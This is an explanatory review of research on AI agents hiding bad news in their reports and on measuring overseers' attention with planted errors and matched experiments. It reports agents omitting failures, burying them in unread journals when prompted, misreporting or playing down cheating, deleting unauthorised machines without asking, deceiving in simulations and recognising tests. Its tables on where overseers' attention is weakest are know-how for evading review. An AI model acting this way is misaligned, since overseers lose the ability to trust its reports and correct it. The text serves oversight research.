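Das and colleagues also built a test that closely matches the problem of a true report that hides bad news. An agent runs software benchmarks overnight, records the results in a journal and posts a morning digest for the team. The results show that the idea under test has failed and that the best-looking number is a measurement fluke. The agent can mislead the team with a digest in which every sentence is true, by starting with the one result worth quoting and leaving the failure in the journal, which nobody opens.

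The experiment had two sessions. In the first, the researchers gave an agent the goal of reporting in this way, but there were no results to report yet, so it could only save a note for later. In the second, an agent with ordinary instructions could read the note and had results to post. All ten fully tested models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, produced the misleading digest in at least one of eight attempts. None did when the first agent had neutral instructions instead.

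The models could therefore bury a failure and would do so when a note told them to, but they showed no tendency to do it unprompted. The researchers' scenario supplied much of what strategic reporting requires. The first agent had a motive, because an earlier project had lost its machine time after honest, heavily qualified write-ups. It also had reason to believe that readers would spend about eleven seconds on each post.

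The result also shows that the difference between low prominence and omission depends on what counts as the report. The agent has left the failure out if the team receives only the digest, but if the team also receives the journal, the agent has put the failure where few people will look.

### Which kinds of hiding have good evidence

The table sorts the main findings by the way in which the adverse item went missing.

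| Finding | Kind | Models or period |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich: reports mention 9.4% of actions | Omission, mostly of routine steps | Real sessions, early 2026 |
| Guo and colleagues: agents do not disclose obstacles and sometimes invent files | Omission and false statement | Models from 2025 or earlier |
| *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*: at least 4.2% of written reports miss or deny damage | Omission and false statement | Published November 2026 |
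| Tang and colleagues: agents announce success too early | False statement | Real sessions, September 2024 to April 2026 |
| OpenAI: Sol plays down cheating or leaves it out | Low prominence and omission | GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 |
| Onyame and colleagues: agents hide the reason for a trade and deny it when asked | False statement | Open models from 2024 and early 2025 |
| Das and colleagues: agents leave a failure in an unread journal | Low prominence or omission | Ten models from 2025 and 2026, after prompting |

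There is good evidence that agents' reports contain false statements and omissions. It comes from both real projects and experiments, and from several research groups using different methods. The rates vary so much with the task that no single figure would be useful to an overseer. Agents seem much more likely to leave out a failure than a change they made.

There is much less evidence on low prominence. OpenAI's summary doesn't separate the cases in which Sol played down its cheating from those in which it left the cheating out, and Das and colleagues prompted the behaviour they measured. The best figures for ordinary work are still Xu and colleagues' estimates that more than half of the information missing from progress reports concerned facts the agent had mentioned, but too vaguely. Vague wording is only one part of prominence, and none of the studies in the table measured whether agents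 place bad news lower in a report than similarly important good news.

None of these studies measured reporting delay either. Most examined an agent's final message, or a single claim and the developer's response to it, so they would count a late admission as an omission. They could also miss an early admission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the log with only the closing message, so an agent that promptly mentioned a problem halfway through a session but did not repeat it at the end would count as having omitted it.

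The closest example to a documented delay is an incident in OpenAI's system card. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI doesn't say how long the delay was or what caused it, and Sol may not have realised at first what it had destroyed.

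Newer models have come out since most of these tests, and they may report differently. Comparisons between older and newer models are mixed. GPT-5 labelled its invented files when most other models of its time did not, and Sol misrepresented finished work less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated conversations. But when OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, Sol more often took serious actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, which can leave an overseer with more to find out.

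## Measuring how much attention overseers have

Whether an agent gains by reporting the 34 lost bookings on the last line depends on how often its overseer reads that far. The reading rates in the booking example are based on an overseer who finishes every report they open. A team can replace this assumption with measurements of when the overseer opens reports, how long they spend on each, and whether they catch errors planted in them.

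### Opening times, reading times and canaries

Opening times are the easiest to collect, because the software that delivers the reports can record them. The share of reports opened sets an upper limit on the reading rate. The team should break this share down by the hour and weekday when the agent filed the report, since the agent may be able to choose those, and by how many other reports were waiting.

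The time a report stays open limits how much of it the overseer could have read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds for a 300-word report, so an overseer who closed it after ten seconds didn't read it all. Leaving a report open for a long time is much weaker evidence that the overseer read it, because they may have left the desk.

Shorter reading times don't always mean less attention. In Grunde-McLaughlin (2026), a new display of an agent's actions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Speed and confidence are therefore not safe substitutes for checking what a reader noticed.

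A team can check this directly with a canary, a known error planted to see whether the reader catches it. Airports do the same when they add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The booking team could add "could not recover 12 genuine bookings" to the notes of a report on a successful job and see whether the overseer asks about it. If the overseer is an AI system, the team can give it the same report many times with the error in different places.

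A canary, a test case planted to see whether overseers notice it, measures attention only if a careful reader would catch it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend planting invented failures and replaying past near misses. For past cases, they suggest first working out the right answer with enough time and resources, then comparing it with what overseers catch under their normal workload.

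### Finding the weakest cell

Suppose that opening and reading times give the "share read" column below. In the reports they read, the overseer catches 90% of canaries on the first line, 60% in the middle and 40% on the last line. Multiplying the share read by these rates gives an estimated catch rate for each cell.

| Day and number of reports waiting | Share read | First line | Middle | Last line |
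|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 | 100% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Tuesday, 40 | 30% | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| Monday, 10 | 95% | 86% | 57% | 38% |
| Monday, 40 | 25% | 23% | 15% | 10% |

Attention is weakest in the cell for the last line of a report that arrives on a Monday when 40 are waiting. Mondays are almost as good as Tuesdays when only ten reports are waiting, so the length of the queue matters much more than the day. This team would gain more from cutting the number of reports than from banning weekend filing. The team should also ask which cells the agent can choose. If the software sends every report immediately, the agent can choose the line where bad news appears but not the row of the table.

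The multiplication assumes that the overseer reads each opened report equally carefully, no matter how many are waiting. An overseer with 40 waiting might read only first lines, which would make the true catch rate in the weakest cell even lower than calculated. The team can check by planting canaries there, but it needs a fair number of them. If the overseer catches 3 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 60%. With 12 out of 40, it narrows to about 18% to 45%.

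The overnight agent files about 80 reports a week, so planting errors in 5% of them would take more than two years to reach 480 canaries, or forty in each of the twelve cells. With only ten canaries per cell, some cells would look bad by chance. Even if the true rate were 30% everywhere, there would be an 86% chance that at least one cell came out at 10% or lower. A better approach is to estimate the table by multiplication and then test the apparent weak spot with new canaries.

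The team should keep the finished table where the agent can't read it, since uneven reading rates are what a strategic sender exploits.

### How many planted dangers reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large canary test that used permission prompts instead of reports. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software showed a plainly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

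Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The drop is good evidence of fatigue only if the testers who saw the command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early.

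Approval rates alone are weak evidence of how closely overseers read. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer might too, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more closely than permission prompts, but plans may also deserve rejection more often.

Other evidence suggests that people who are careful with one kind of item can be careless with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers aware of a security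 or privacy problem involving agents said they often skipped close review of some type of action, compared with 43% of the rest. These figures are self-reported, but they are a good reason to measure reading rates separately for summaries, lists of changes and requests for permission.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went ahead with automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code is in that file, so a user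 could read the whole prompt and still miss the danger.

Zhong and colleagues relied on publicly reported problems, so their counts don't measure how often approval fails, but the problems do show why users might give up on prompts. In a separate test of simple file tasks, four widely used agents asked for approval an average of 0.4 to 2.2 times per task, even though the test software chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. A long job can involve hundreds of file operations and commands.

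### Habituation or earned trust

Reviewers may also become less careful over months of supervising agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub, a website where programmers share projects. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Each reviewer had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and together they made 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

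Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. When reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

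Reviewers might have become more approving because they had learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues looked for evidence against this explanation in four ways:

- **Experience and date:** If the agents had improved, approval should depend on the date more than on the reviewer's experience. Experience turned out to be the better predictor. But the two increase together, and half the reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews from which to separate them.
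- **Size:** The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were probably not approving more just because the changes were simpler.
- **Human code:** Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general, but an improvement in the agents' code would produce the same contrast.
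- **Comments:** Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points made 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as before.

Yu and colleagues give most weight to the comments, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This is doubtful, because reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would attract fewer comments even under the same scrutiny. The theory of rational inattention also predicts that readers will check less as problems become rarer. Yu and colleagues concede that they did not directly measure whether the code improved.

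The time between submission and review is also an ambiguous measure of attention. Its median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues. An overseer who treated it as reading time would conclude that scrutiny had more than tripled.

Canaries, which are errors planted to test reviewers, would help because the team can keep their difficulty constant. If a reviewer approves more and also misses more canaries, scrutiny has fallen. The team can then decide whether the agent's record justifies less scrutiny.

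### Fatigue within a session

Attention can also fall during a single job. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three of them read the agent's plan carefully. While the agent worked, two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, the engineers mostly judged the job by whether the Excel file looked right. None could correctly recall how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

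The observations suggest that a problem mentioned halfway through a job may get less attention than one mentioned in the plan, so a team that measures reading rates should also record the stage of the job. However, four people are too few to support a general rule, and an engineer can supervise a script well without counting its functions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines what happens when a system sends more and more actions to a reviewer who gets tired. The study combines a small set of data with a simulation. The data are 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and an AI model's risk scores for many of them. Three reviewers also sorted the actions by risk, with only moderate agreement, a kappa of 0.52:

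kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, reviewers who agree 70% of the time when chance alone would produce 37.5% have a kappa of 0.52. Turan's reviewers were an AI model playing three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. If human reviewers disagree as much, one who doesn't report an item may have read it and judged it harmless. A canary should therefore be something that every reviewer would report, such as lost bookings.

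The tiring reviewer exists only in the simulation, which assumes that

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond capacity), with a minimum of 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending this reviewer more actions improves safety at first, because fewer dangerous ones run without review, but beyond a certain point it makes safety worse, because the reviewer is too tired to catch them. At the best setting, the system sends 64% of actions for review and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends them all, 57% get through. With a capacity of 50, the best setting is to send 72%, which lets 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% if the system sends them all.

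Turan acknowledges that this rise and fall follows from the assumed fatigue. The formula also allows no recovery from rest and starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their catch rate later fell, which fits the general shape of Turan's curve, but a team would need its own canary results to find the point where more review does harm.

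Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. To choose and enforce it, they would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per item, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the work, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

Better agents may make it harder to keep reviewers alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to ensure consistent checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Suppose a check takes $2 worth of a reviewer's time and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. The bonus must be at least $20 if one report in ten contains an error, but $200 if one in a hundred does. If the team plants errors (canaries) in four more reports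 per hundred and pays the bonus for those too, $40 is enough. Canaries can therefore increase the attention they are used to measure, and reviewers may check less often than measured if the team stops using them.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues warn that declining attention could also change how agents write. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their work. A tired overseer may approve a report because it reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers are then less likely to read carefully, which makes their next approvals even less reliable. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has checked the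 work.

The table of reading rates suggests that an overseer who opens every report but skims would teach an agent to bury bad news faster than one who approves most reports unread. This assumes the overseer rejects a job whenever they notice a loss and approves it otherwise. On a Tuesday with ten reports waiting, they would approve 10% of jobs with the loss on the first line and 60% with the loss on the last, so training on these approvals would strongly reward putting the loss last. On a Monday with 40 waiting, when most reports go unread, they would approve 77% and 90%, a much smaller difference.

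Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential", and their position paper contains no new data. They cite evidence for some of its steps, including studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy and preferred AI models that agreed with them. They do not show that approvals from tired overseers have entered an agent's training and changed its reports. They suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Finding such a link would not prove that the loop exists, since long, difficult jobs could both tire the overseer and produce different reports.

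Mitchell and colleagues also reply to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person using an agent must authorise its actions while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference in workload is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. One of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity during essay writing, not supervision.

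They argue that tools are necessary but that better tools and explanations won't be enough, because using them still takes the critical attention that heavy reliance on AI wears down. Grunde-McLaughlin's finding of greater speed and confidence but little gain in accuracy supports their caution.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences can't reliably produce them if people prefer reports that discourage scrutiny. They would accept such training only if developers checked people's approvals against a separate measure of oversight quality, which canary results could provide.

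### The costs of measuring people

Recording when employees open reports and how long they read is workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. A team can limit this risk by storing rates for each cell of the table instead of for each person, and by deleting the individual records. That works less well for a team with one overseer, because the team's average is that person's record.

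Reviewers may also game the metric. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. An overseer judged on reading time can leave reports open during lunch, and one judged on how often they overrule the agent can reject sound work. Canaries are harder to game, but a reviewer might learn to recognise them if they always mention an unfamiliar clinic or the same number of bookings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to cheat than a penalty would.

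Canaries also put false information into reports that people rely on. The overseer might phone a clinic about bookings that were never lost or, after several tests, dismiss a real loss as another test. The team should keep a separate list of canaries that the overseer can check before acting, and at the end of each day correct any that the overseer missed.

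## Testing whether an agent adapts its reports to the reader's attention

Once a team knows where its overseer's attention is weakest, it can test whether the agent exploits this. The team gives the agent the same job many times, varies what the agent knows about the reader, and compares when and where the bad news appears. The studies below cover most parts of this experiment, but none combines them all.

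### Building matched jobs

Each job needs an adverse version and a neutral version that differ in one event. In the adverse version of the booking job, the clean-up script permanently deletes 34 genuine bookings. In the neutral version, it moves 34 old bookings to an archive, where the clinics can still open them. Both events happen at the same step, and the agent can report either in one sentence.

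Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, built 100 such pairs. In each original record of an agent's work, a database query never returned its results. An AI model rewrote that event so the results arrived. Automatic checks confirmed that the key passages still matched word for word, and Rocchia reviewed any other changed lines.

The agent also has to notice the event, because it can't deliberately hide what it doesn't know. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The deletion should therefore produce an explicit message, such as "34 records permanently deleted".

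Asking the agent afterwards is a weaker check. When Rocchia asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether any query had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 records, but the question may have alerted it to the gap. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) measures separately whether an assistant understood a planted message and whether it told its user, because an assistant that stayed silent may not have understood the message.

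### Describing the reader

The team then randomly varies three details it gives the agent about its overseer: whether the overseer reads carefully or is busy, has ten or forty reports waiting, and will receive this one on a Tuesday or a Saturday. If the team randomizes each detail independently, every report provides evidence about the effects of all three.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this method to vary 12 features of simulated workplaces, collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models. The calendar date and whether the scenario implied that a person would review the AI's actions both had weak or inconsistent effects on misconduct, such as withholding an important message from a chief executive. This is some evidence that agents don't respond strongly to oversight. But the researchers did not vary how closely the reviewer would read, or measure where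 and when agents reported bad news.

The description of the reader should give facts, such as "The overseer has twenty minutes for forty reports", rather than instructions, such as "keep it short", so that the agent has to decide how to adapt its report. The team should also try several wordings. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), AI negotiators closed more deals when each turn included a general reminder to act with urgency than when it included a countdown. An agent might likewise respond to "the overseer is very busy" but ignore the number of reports waiting.

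To test whether an agent reports differently on weekends, the team should change the date in a simulated calendar and run all versions in random order on the same real days. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics problem every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average score, perhaps because demand on the servers changes. A team that ran its weekend condition on real weekends could mistake this kind of rhythm for a response to the reader.

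The agent also needs a clock, because language models have no sense of time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set period and found that GPT-6 Astra typically missed the target by a factor of 1.2, and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then deliberately slept, so some agents can already wait for a chosen moment. A simpler option is to give the agent a tool that sends a report either immediately or at a time the agent specifies. A simulated clock lets the test cover a weekend in seconds.

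### Four outcomes

The table defines the outcomes, with values from the invented reports on the lost bookings.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Reported openly | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting delay | Time from the event in the log to its first mention | 30 minutes | 6 days, 16 hours and 20 minutes |
| Position | Number of words before the item | 0 | 25 |
| Share of words | Words about the item, divided by all words in the report | 62% | 17% |
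| Bundled material | Other reports sent in the same hour | 0 | 30 |

If an agent never mentions the loss, there is no delay or position to measure. If the team left these cases out, the agent that hid the most could look the best. The team can avoid this problem by recording a yes or no for whether the loss appeared in the opening lines of a report within a day, and counting an omission as a no.

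Software can find most mentions by searching for the number of bookings, especially if the team picks an unusual one. If an AI judge has to interpret the wording, people should check its decisions on borderline cases. Rocchia's judge classified each answer as omitting the missing data, mentioning it in passing, or clearly flagging it. Rocchia agreed with 15 of 15 sampled verdicts of omission but only 11 of 15 verdicts that the answer had clearly flagged the missing data. One of the study's main comparisons depended on four verdicts of the latter kind, and Rocchia confirmed one of them, so under rules fixed in advance, Rocchia drew no conclusion from that comparison.

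A simulated reader could combine several aspects of prominence in one score. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI model that reads a reply at an ordinary pace and accepts only what the text states. Its verdicts matched the majority of human annotators on 82% of 300 replies. A team could show a similar model only as much text as a busy overseer would read, then ask it how many patients have lost their appointments.

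### Comparing adverse items with neutral ones

A shorter report is usually good service to a busy reader, and some items will lose their place in it. The sign of strategic reporting is that adverse items lose more than neutral ones:

difference = (adverse, busy − adverse, careful) − (neutral, busy − neutral, careful)

Consider three agents, scored by how often they put the item in the opening lines.

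| Agent | Adverse, careful | Adverse, busy | Neutral, careful | Neutral, busy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens everything | 70% | 55% | 70% | 55% | 0 points |
| Hides adverse items | 70% | 55% | 70% | 70% | −15 points |
| Puts adverse items first | 70% | 85% | 70% | 55% | +30 points |

A test with only adverse items couldn't distinguish the first agent from the second, because both go from 70% to 55%. The neutral items show that the first agent cuts back on both kinds of item for a busy reader, while the second cuts back only on bad news.

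The choice of neutral item affects the result. Archiving old bookings matters less than losing bookings, so an agent that served a busy reader well would leave out the archiving first and score above zero. An agent that did this but also hid some losses might score about zero and look harmless. The team can guard against this by adding a third version of the job with similarly important good news, such as the recovery of 34 bookings that the clinics had thought lost.

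The starting rates should also be similar. Suppose adverse items fall from 90% to 80% and neutral items from 50% to 40%. Both fall by ten percentage points, so the difference between the two drops is zero. But the odds of finding an adverse item in the opening lines fall by more than half, from 9:1 to 4:1, while the odds for a neutral item fall by only a third. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because they treat a change from 1% to 5% as much larger than one from 50% to 54%. A team should choose its scale before seeing the results.

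### How many reports the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall from 70% to 55% in the share of adverse items placed in the opening lines. It might aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of reports needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²

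where *p* is 0.70, *q* is 0.55 and *m* is their average, 0.625. The result is (1.342 + 0.568)² / 0.0225, or 162.1, which rounds up to 163 reports per group.

The four-group comparison needs nearly twice as many in each group, because the neutral items add uncertainty of their own:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four groups) / difference²

For the agent that hides adverse items, the sum is 0.8775 and the difference is 0.15, so the team needs about 306 reports per group, or 1,224 across the four groups. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about nine times as many reports.

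Because the team chooses each fact about the reader independently, it can use the same 1,224 reports to test carefulness, queue length and day of the week. But three tests at the 5% level have up to a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent and the agent ignores all three facts. A stricter level for each test would lower this chance but require more reports.

These formulas treat each report as separate evidence. A team that ran the booking job 306 times in each group would learn a lot about how the agent reports that accident and little about how it reports others. A better design uses many jobs, runs each in all four versions, and calculates one difference per job.

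The team can then use a test like Rocchia's, which randomly reverses the sign of each job's difference and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. In one of Rocchia's comparisons, 24 pairs differed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in eight million times (2 × ½²⁴). In the comparison that depended on the unreliable judge, only four pairs differed, and although all four pointed the same way, the probability of that happening by chance was 12.5% (2 × ½⁴). When all the differences are the same size, at least six jobs must differ for this test to reach the 5% level.

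### Innocent results that look like hiding

Bad news often takes longer to confirm. A conscientious agent checks whether the bookings are really gone before reporting a loss, which delays the report. The four-group comparison cancels out this delay if the agent spends the same time checking for both readers; otherwise, the comparison will be misleading. The team can measure the time to the report both from the deletion and from the log entry that confirmed the loss.

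An agent may also report late because it is bad at describing unfinished work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents label each message with the stage the job had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label at 87% to 89% of checkpoints after the job was complete, but at only 6% to 12% of checkpoints partway through. Most of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed. Nothing in the task gave the agents a reason to hide their progress. An agent with this weakness should report neutral items late too.

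In ordinary work, hard jobs produce both more failures and longer reports, a form of the selection problem that complicates the earnings studies. Matched jobs avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which runs contain the accident. Naturally occurring failures are more realistic but don't allow this control. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The researchers couldn't randomly assign which reviews would be incomplete, although they controlled where the defects were planted.

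A team can also create a false result by adjusting the job until the agent misbehaves. For example, it might rewrite the booking job several times, testing only with a busy reader, and stop when the agent buries the loss in eight of ten runs. Some of those eight will be due to luck, so the number would probably drop in the next ten runs with any reader. If the team uses a careful reader for those runs, it will attribute the drop to the reader. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had to modify their own scenarios because misconduct was rare, call this circular analysis. They reduced the risk by trying each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. A team should also run its final test on jobs it did not use while making adjustments.

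### If the agent recognises the test

An agent that suspects a test may report bad news prominently to every reader, which would make the difference close to zero. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each company that the study followed over time, the newest model scored highest, so current models may do better still.

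Models also think about tests without being prompted to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that during one stage of training its o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A lack of such remarks does not show that a model isn't thinking about tests. In one scenario, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of that stage to 2.7% in the released model, and OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about these things or only stopped writing about them.

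It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

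A team can check whether its agent behaves differently when it is told about a test by repeating part of the experiment with a note that the job is a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) added such a note in an experiment on bias, and the bias fell in almost all the models. If the note makes the agent report bad news more prominently, the original experiment may have underestimated how much the agent hides. If the note changes nothing, being tested may not affect the agent's reports, or the agent may have already recognised the test without the note.

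Recognizing a test can also make an agent seem to adapt to the reader's attention when it doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues found that implying human review changed how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. If a careful reader makes the job look more like a test than a busy one does, the agent might report losses more openly to the careful reader only for that reason. To check, the team can ask a separate copy of the model to judge whether each session was a test, and compare its answers for the two readers. The team can also compare the experimental sessions with its own real ones. Li and colleagues advise taking the real sessions from the same family of models, because models find some families' work more test-like than others'.

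### What a result of zero rules out

With 306 reports in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about ten percentage points either side of the result. Even if the measured difference were zero, the agent could still be hiding one adverse item in ten from busy readers. To conclude that the effect is negligible, the team should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and collect enough reports to bring the whole interval within that limit. Rocchia had not planned such a test, and for one likely case had estimated only a 29% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. For these reasons, and because the judge was unreliable, Rocchia did not claim that there was no effect.

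A null result also applies only to the facts about the reader that the team tested. An agent that ignores a line about the length of the queue might still adapt its reports after months of replies from an overseer who never asks about Saturdays. The team could test this by giving the agent a made-up history of such replies.

### Two simulations a team could adapt

Some simulations already record what really happened, so a team could add a reader with varying attention to one of them instead of building a new simulation. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulates a trading firm run by copies of one older open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two traders take positions over ten rounds and report them to a manager who can't see the actual positions. The software records those positions, so it detects every false report without a judge.

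In one version of the firm, a fixed rule bases each trader's budget on what the trader actually did, so a false report gains nothing. In the other, the manager divides the money according to the reports. Traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions under the fixed rule and in 4 of 1,200 when the manager decided and a false report might have gained them money. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether traders withheld useful market signals from each other. Under the fixed rule, pressure from the firm's founder raised the rate of withholding from 1.7% to 6.1%. When the manager controlled the money, the rate was 3.3% without pressure and 4.1% with it, too close to show an effect. They regard this question as unresolved.

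A team would learn almost nothing about the reader's influence from false reports this rare, but every report has a time and a layout. The team could tell each trading agent that its manager supervises either two people or forty, then let the agent choose when to report a loss and what other information to put around it.

The same study shows why comparisons need a baseline. In reviews with a clear tone, the manager praised a trader while cutting their money 66 times and criticised a trader while increasing it only 5 times. Those counts alone would suggest a habit of softening bad news. However, 87% of those reviews were favourable, so about 78 cuts would have come with praise even if tone and money had been unrelated, slightly more than the actual 66.

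*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) is a better starting point for studying prominence because its agents often mislead with true statements. Each agent represents an employee and helps to assign work in a simulated office. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have said privately that they want to avoid their colleague Bob, but one of them must work with him. Another agent keeps asking for reasons, and the agents have instructions not to reveal what their employees said in private. Of 135 agents built on open models that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled only by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

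One variation closely resembles the four-group comparison. A colleague, George, asks to meet Alice at four o'clock, the only time Bob is free. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted George's request and used it as a fixed commitment, and so as a reason not to meet Bob, in 8 of 10 runs. The agents usually offered to move George's meeting when Alice had no wish to avoid Bob. George's request could have served as an excuse in both cases, so whether the agents used it that way depended on Alice's motive.

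Agents that hid things in one way did not always hide them in another. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 Sol agents made no deceptive statements, while every agent built on another model, Kimi K3, made at least one. Yet the Kimi K3 agents rarely used the excuse about George. A team should therefore test delay and low prominence separately. It would also need to give the agents a mistake of their own to report, since an agent that keeps Alice's secret is following a reasonable instruction.

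### Checking whether style shifts as readers tire

A team can also look for adaptation in everyday reports. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring whether an agent's style changes along with signs that its overseer is tired, which they call style-fatigue covariance analysis. The style might become more confident, easier to skim, or longer and denser. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together:

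covariance = average of (fatigue − average fatigue) × (style − average style)

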